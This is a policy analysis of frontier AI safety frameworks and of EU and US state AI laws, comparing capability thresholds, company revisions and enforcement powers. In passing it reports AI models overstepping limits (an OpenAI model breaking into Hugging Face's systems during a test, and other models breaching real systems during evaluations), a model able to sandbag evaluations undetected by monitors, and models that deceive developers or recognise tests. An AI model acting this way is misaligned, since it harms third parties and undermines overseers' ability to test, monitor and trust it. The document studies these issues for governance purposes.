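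The finding is only indirectly relevant to AI. The paperwork required to open a shop is weak evidence of how a government treats an unproven hazard, and heavy rules on new businesses may mainly protect old ones. Still, the same mechanism should apply to AI if voters think AI companies will impose risks on everyone else. It is also consistent with Vogel's early work, in which American suspicion of business produced coercive environmental laws, though it fits the national figures less well because Aghion and colleagues group the United States with the high-trust countries that regulate lightly. The relevant distrust for AI may be of the particular companies, which a question about "most people" does not measure.

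Public opinion and law can be closely correlated. Across about twenty countries, support for government control of wages accounts for 39% of the variation in how rigid employment law is. If AI policy worked the same way, countries with more worried publics would have stricter AI rules. The wage correlation could arise because voters got the laws they wanted, because people came to favour the laws they grew up with, or both. Researchers could better separate these explanations for new AI laws by surveying people before a law passes and again after it takes effect.

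### Testing culture directly

Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues describe a more direct test in *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*. Their ongoing project on environmental, health and safety risks in the United States, Europe and China will test the cultural theory of risk against other explanations, such as the influence of interest groups. The theory holds that people fear whatever threatens the kind of social order they prefer. The researchers combine statistics on a representative sample of risks with detailed histories of individual cases, and Wiener and colleagues mention a smaller sample of 30 for this purpose. Swedlow's team also ranks risks by size and compares the ranking with the effort governments put into regulating them, which could help answer Vogel's objection about importance.

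An equivalent test for AI would need more than one score per country. Researchers could separately rate each country's rules on biological misuse, cyberattacks, fraud and faulty medical tools, and record when evidence of each danger appeared, to capture how early each government acted relative to what it knew. They would still have fewer independent cases than scores, because a single statute such as the EU's AI Act covers several of these dangers.

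## How company triggers have worked in practice

AI developers have applied trigger-based rules to themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. The companies had to do little to comply while their models fell well short of the thresholds. In 2025 and 2026 models began to reach them, and the companies had to decide how to handle doubtful test results, expensive safeguards and rivals that might not wait. Few governments have had to make such decisions, so the companies' record is the best evidence of how these triggers work.

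### One framework, step by step

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), starts with four kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

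For each threat, staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Those abilities define a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google tests each new model before its first outside release, and tests later versions again if they seem meaningfully more capable. Since a model might cross a critical level between tests, Google also sets a lower alert threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with help from outside experts if they need it. If they think the model is still far from the critical level, they may adjust the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

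A model that has reached a critical level needs safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and protecting the weights from theft. Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept the case before release. For weapons and cyberattacks, only outside release has to wait. Google may keep training the model and using it internally, as long as it considers the weights secure enough.

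METR compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
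| Tests that try to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies that published policies promised safeguards, but several left out the parts that would make the policy a trigger. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit or later, twenty companies had promised to publish such policies, so at least eight had not published one.

Thresholds that sound alike can also differ a good deal. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta counts only dangers that its model would "uniquely enable". If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's.

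### When tests cannot rule out danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's lower biological threshold, though it had not established this. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google has since written this kind of doubt into a threshold. A model reaches Google's level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

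In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It concluded that the model could not, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it might pursue goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Treating a doubtful case as if it had crossed the threshold is sensible when the duty is only to write a report, but companies will be less willing to do so when the duty is to stop.

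OpenAI faced a more expensive decision that August. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before release for a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability needs those safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

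On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The duty therefore took effect before anyone had determined whether the model was over the threshold, and public release came 27 days after the first warning.

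The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged for itself whether its safeguards met that standard. When tested with attempts to evade its safeguards and get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other defences, such as software that screens conversations for abuse. The threshold provides no way to determine whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough.

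It is also hard to say how much of the caution came from the threshold. Shortly before the August announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, by which time it had set new security and safety requirements.

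The break-in exposed a gap in the framework. The strictest duties during development applied only to models that OpenAI rated Critical. Astra was the first to get that rating, so those duties did not apply to the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. A trigger tied to release does not cover harm that a model causes during testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

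### How the companies rewrote their rules

Developers have changed their triggers often. These are some of the main revisions:

| Date | Developer and version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own sets off more testing, no longer stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | High-risk models may go on sale with safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
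| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | The promise to pause now depends on what rivals do |
| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | New "tracked" levels cover significant but less than severe harm |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | The company announces that it will revise its framework |

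Anthropic made the most disputed change. Its 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

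Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument works better as an argument for regulation. Anthropic accepts this, and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

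Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed, or are about to cross, the threshold for automated AI research. Neither applies in a close race where one leading competitor lacks strong safety measures, which seems the most likely case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

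The other two companies also take rivals into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. It also says that some of its security recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them. Each policy is reasonable on its own, but together they could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. All three companies make their caution depend partly on competitors despite having different internal cultures, which suggests that commercial interests shape these rules more than habits of handling evidence do.

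Google's April 2026 revision added duties for biological risks below the critical level but loosened the rules on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The previous version had critical levels for misalignment, while the new one gives stealth and situational awareness only a tracked level, which does not require a safety case.

None of the three frameworks gives an outside auditor or a government a veto over release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case for release depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve it. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Google's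 framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

### Broken promises or better judgment

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy. Critics reply that the company presented its commitment to pause as unconditional, and that people who relied on it had no reason to expect it to depend on what rivals did.

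Other critics argue that the industry has been passing tripwires for years. In 2020, a list of signs that should stop AI development might have included models that deceive their developers or pretend to share their aims. Models have since shown behaviour that at least resembles this, and development has continued. These critics want companies to act as if they had committed in 2020 to stop at such signs, and to pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards the models need.

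This is a useful check on people's tendency to get used to each new capability. It would make a weaker rule, because nobody in 2020 specified the safeguards, and a pause that lasts until researchers agree might never end. Some early tripwires were also mistaken. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level the policy had set, did not justify them.

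The timing of a revision can suggest whether a company has learned something or is avoiding a burden. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first had to meet its security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It reasoned that a few disloyal employees would add little to a danger that comes mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if the company had made it a year earlier.

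Similarly, Anthropic replaced its threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after admitting that crossing it was hard to rule out. The new threshold is much higher. It is met if a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. However, the new policy also calls for an assessment of sabotage risk as soon as sabotage is plausible, so much of the old duty remains.

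### How far the tests can be trusted

A company learns little from a test once models get top scores on it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but an outsider would find it harder to repeat.

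Tests can also understate what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. Its first policy had called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with better algorithms. The company later dropped the figure because its methods could not support such a confident prediction. Buffers are still useful, but developers mostly have to guess how large to make them.

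A model may also recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings come largely from experiments in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does.

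They still make good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets outside the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better trained, but a model that recognised the trap would also have left the targets alone.

For automated AI research, the relevant evidence is mostly inside the companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of the work. An outsider would need Google's internal records to check this. Under its July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed steady. Yet progress in that case would depend heavily on AI, and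 nobody can observe how fast it would have been without the tools, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

The biology trial described earlier shows how far test results can be from practical success. In early 2025 OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet in the trial, novices with mid-2025 chatbots were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. The 2025 safeguards may therefore have been a response to a false alarm, though the trial was too small to settle this and the companies had to decide before the results were available.

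### What a regulator would have to accept

A regulator that took over these triggers would have to defend its tests against developers with a lot of money at stake. Lawyers could dispute the meaning of words such as "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's Critical threshold. A company that cannot rule out danger can act on that finding without persuading anyone else, much as NIH could attach containment rules to its grants, but a regulator may have to persuade a court.

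The companies' models did well on relevant tests, and those results would probably have given a European regulator enough scientific support to defend the same decisions under the Pfizer ruling. An American agency without an estimate of the risk might have lost in court under the benzene opinion. American companies have thus tolerated more uncertainty than American courts might allow an agency to tolerate.

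The regulator would also need the power to change its thresholds. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into a statute in 2023, the law would now require stronger safeguards for an ability that the company soon decided did not need them, and it would lack the threshold for AI research that the company added in 2024. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice avoid this problem by letting developers define their own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how it meets such requirements, but kept the practices that go beyond the law in its voluntary policy, which it can rewrite. A regulator could at least require developers to publish their reasons for a change before any model comes close to the threshold.

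Most alarms may turn out to be false. Acting on them can still be right, as in the earlier worked example, but some of the burden falls on other people, who will complain. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

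OpenAI's internal procedure for its most serious alerts is a reasonable model for handling false alarms. Staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but also forces a quick decision. A regulator would need much longer than 30 minutes to clear a new model, and every extra week would make a false alarm more expensive and the next alarm harder to act on.

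## AI thresholds in European and American state law

Legislatures have made parts of these company policies compulsory. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026. Each of the four laws contains a number that mostly serves to determine which developers are covered, although it makes the law look like a trigger-based rule. Covered developers must write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the statutes give little guidance on where to set them.

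| Law | What brings a developer under it | Who can change that test | Main duty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, secure it | The Commission may demand restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Take reasonable care, be able to shut down, not release at unreasonable risk | The Attorney General could have sued |
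| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue over $500 million for most duties | The legislature | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | The legislature | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | The legislature | As in New York, with a yearly audit | None specified |

### Europe's presumption

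The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

It is up to the Commission to designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. This partly makes up for the difference between compute and tonnage thresholds, since a model that spreads widely can come under the law without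 further training. But the Commission has to designate models one at a time. It can also change the 10²⁵ threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show roughly how many models each threshold covers. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and three above 10²⁶: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None of the three is from Anthropic or Google, probably because outsiders can't estimate how much compute those companies use, not because they use little. Outsiders can verify a model's compute figure only with access to the developer's records.

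Article 55 sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. None of these duties depends on evidence that the particular model is dangerous. The duties are also very broad, and Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result should delay a release.

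### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the company decides in advance what it will do if the model reaches that tier. The company may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

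This is a legally backed if-then commitment, and the closest any of these laws comes to a capability trigger. But the company sets the trigger itself. The code lists the dangers that every signatory must consider, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, without specifying how much help to a would-be bioterrorist is too much.

The drafters argued about whether anyone outside the company should check its judgment. The final code requires outside evaluators, except when a model resembles one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find qualified people. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions. Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

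### What the Commission would have to show

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it may then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

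Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand safeguards if its evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to a standard of proof. For restricting or withdrawing a model, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least a substantiated concern there too, since it would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to withdraw a model than to demand safeguards.

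That wording is close to the Pfizer ruling, which let authorities act on an uncertain risk but not on conjecture. The model in the worked example had a 15.5% chance of being dangerous after a test flagged it. A test with known error rates, followed by the Commission's own evaluation, should be enough to substantiate that risk, and nothing in the Act requires the danger to be more likely than not. Pointing out that nobody had proved the model safe would not do so. The Commission must also be able to run a competent evaluation, which depends more on its technical capacity than on the law.

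### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024, three months after the EU completed the AI Act. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. It would also have needed a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would use the shutdown. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

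The bill's central provision was a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. TSCA used the same phrase for the risk that the EPA had to show. But the bill placed the duty on the developer first, and did not require the state to write a separate rule for each product.

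The bill's "unreasonable risk" standard could have come closer to the decision rule than any number in these laws, though it is less precise than 10²⁶ FLOP. American courts have long judged negligence partly by a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the loss. A court applying it to the bill could have found a 15.5% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe unreasonable if $2 billion of safeguards would have prevented most of it. But before releasing the model, the developer would have had to guess how a court would rule.

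In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objection was sound, but it is unlikely to have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ figure and adds a revenue test that exempts even more developers from its main duties. Wrongly exempting a developer does sacrifice less protection under SB 53, however, because the law requires less of the companies it covers.

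### What the legislatures removed

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027.

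Both laws lost much of their force before they were finalized. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what the sponsors cut "to address opposition concerns". The changes in New York can be seen by comparing the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that first passed, with its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text that replaced it.

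| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| SB 53: revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| SB 53: adjusting which developers it covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| SB 53: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
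| RAISE: release at an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Forbidden | No such rule |
| RAISE: remedies | Penalties and court orders | Penalties |
| RAISE: maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE: smaller models trained on a large model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate test |

Some changes strengthened the laws. New York's first text counted only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The final text lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people, as in California, and adds to the list of dangers models that evade their developer's control. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can demand further disclosures without new legislation.

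Dropping the test for smaller models made by distillation may have been wise. Distillation had attracted attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. CSIS points out that a rule naming the technique would have missed small, powerful models made by other methods. Such a rule would have become outdated, much as the American rule on modified plants did once developers stopped using *Agrobacterium*.

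Illinois kept the audit requirement that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Dougherty (2026), of Capitol News Illinois, reports that no other state requires yearly independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Domestic interests can explain the difference between California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, and Illinois, where none does. They explain New York less well, because it isn't home to a leading developer either and still gave up nearly everything the companies disliked.

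### Companies write the thresholds

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and applying safeguards based on the results, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois use nearly the same list. SB 53 does not make "expert-level assistance" in making a weapon a trigger for any safeguard, although its definition of catastrophic risk mentions such assistance. The developer only has to explain how it would decide whether a model provides that assistance and what it would do if so.

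If a company's tests cannot rule out that its new model would help novices make a biological weapon, SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the tests and their results by the time it releases the model, disclose the extent of outside involvement, and follow its own framework. Releasing the model without safeguards breaks the law if the framework requires them after an inconclusive result, but is allowed if the framework requires them only after a clear positive result.

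SB 53 makes the voluntary promises binding, which matters because companies have often rewritten them. A developer can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish the revision and its reasons three weeks later. Outsiders might notice sooner, because the developer would publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release.

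The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for failing to apply a specific safeguard at a specific test score if it committed to do so, but a breach is hard to prove if it committed only to "appropriate measures". SB 1047 addressed this by requiring protocols detailed enough for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such requirement, and the California Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. New York's law is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail". The incentive may already be affecting what companies commit to, since OpenAI keeps its more demanding practices out of the framework it wrote for legal compliance.

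California's fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined that much. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million.

Enforcement also requires someone to discover the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement of SB 53 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audit should help, because under the senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, has no financial stake in the developer and receives the same fee whatever it finds. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the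 thresholds in that framework are sensible.

### Principles or rules

In the memorandum she issued with the first RAISE Act, Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers could fairly ask what the act's ban on "unreasonable risk" meant, and New York removed the ban rather than define the term.

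A specific rule makes a developer's duties clear and a breach easy to prove, but it may soon be out of date, as Anthropic's early threshold for self-copying models was. A principle lasts longer, but someone has to decide what it requires in each case. Under SB 1047, judges would have decided. In the EU, companies decide first, under a negotiated code, and the Commission can overrule them. The American state laws that passed leave the decision to the companies. This avoids the rigidity of rules and most of the legal uncertainty of principles, but the states give up nearly all control over the outcome.

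AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that bargain, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI and that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency. This is a sound starting point, because disclosure places a light burden on developers and produces evidence that a later legislature could use. But the three states also made their most specific provision, the compute threshold, slow to correct. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train when SB 53 took effect will need less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ within three years. The law will probably still cover the newest models, because leading developers keep using more compute, but it will miss later models that reach the same capabilities with less.

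New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no information about the model. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The requirement is closer to registration than licensing, because officials cannot refuse a complete statement on the ground that they think the model is dangerous.

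### Reports that wait for harm

Process rules are worth having partly because they give regulators early evidence, and incident reports should be the best source of it. California allows 15 days to report an incident. New York allows 72 hours, and so does Illinois, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). All three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Deadlines in Europe's code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment.

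The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California narrowed several categories to events that have already caused harm. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois copied the definition. One category does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

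In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The three state laws would probably not require a report unless the model had also deceived OpenAI. The first version of New York's law probably would have, because it covered a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The European code should also cover the break-in, since it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The American laws therefore still contain a rule that depends on demonstrated harm, although they are meant to anticipate harm.

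Officials might learn of such events because the state laws require large developers to send them confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and what officials learn from them depends on what the company chose to assess.

### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared nine documents: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of Europe's code, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all require developers to secure model weights.

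European and American state rules differ in scope. SB 1047 would have bound cloud providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing, from developers that had spent $100 million in a year, and it uses no FLOP count. The current American bills cover only disasters with dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. Europe's rules also cover violations of fundamental rights, harm to the environment and a single death.

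CSIS attributes the agreement to people more than to any one government's influence. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues name Bengio among the reviewers of their draft. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, often alongside the same civil society groups. Some of the shared rules began in the United States, since the 10²⁶ figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), relies directly on EU rules. As introduced, it would shield developers from liability for many critical harms if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and it would accept a promise to follow EU safety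 requirements as meeting that condition.

The nine documents do not reflect independent judgments that safety frameworks work. Six are state bills whose sponsors borrowed from one another, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence legislators. CSIS also selected documents about frontier safety, so its comparison excludes governments that decided against such rules. Still, the pattern is fairly good evidence of policy diffusion. Shared advisers and companies can explain why an Illinois law and an EU code call for the same document, but they explain less well why only the EU can act on the document's contents.

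### Was California more cautious than Europe?

SB 1047 is a counterexample to the view that Europe regulates with precaution while America is permissive. CSIS writes that nobody was likely to introduce such a bill in Europe, and that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. European legislators never considered mandatory shutdown powers or duties on cloud providers, and member governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers at all. Laura Caroli, the lead author, advises a political group in the European Parliament and should know the debate well, but her source for what supporters would have thought is unnamed experts.

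Some of the contrast comes from how the two systems make law. Any California senator can introduce an ambitious bill, while almost all EU legislation starts with a proposal from the Commission, which has usually consulted governments and industry first. Extreme proposals are therefore more visible in America, even if opinion is the same in both places. But SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature in California, the state with the most to lose from driving developers away, and failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, people would probably now cite California as the home of precautionary AI regulation.

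The laws in force better fit the familiar picture of Europe as the stricter regulator. Europe covers more models and more kinds of harm, its fines are larger, and only its regulator may order a model off the market. Some state rules are stricter, such as New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audit, which allows none of the European code's exceptions. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled the company to do so. The European Commission's powers took effect four months later, but the American states still have no comparable powers.

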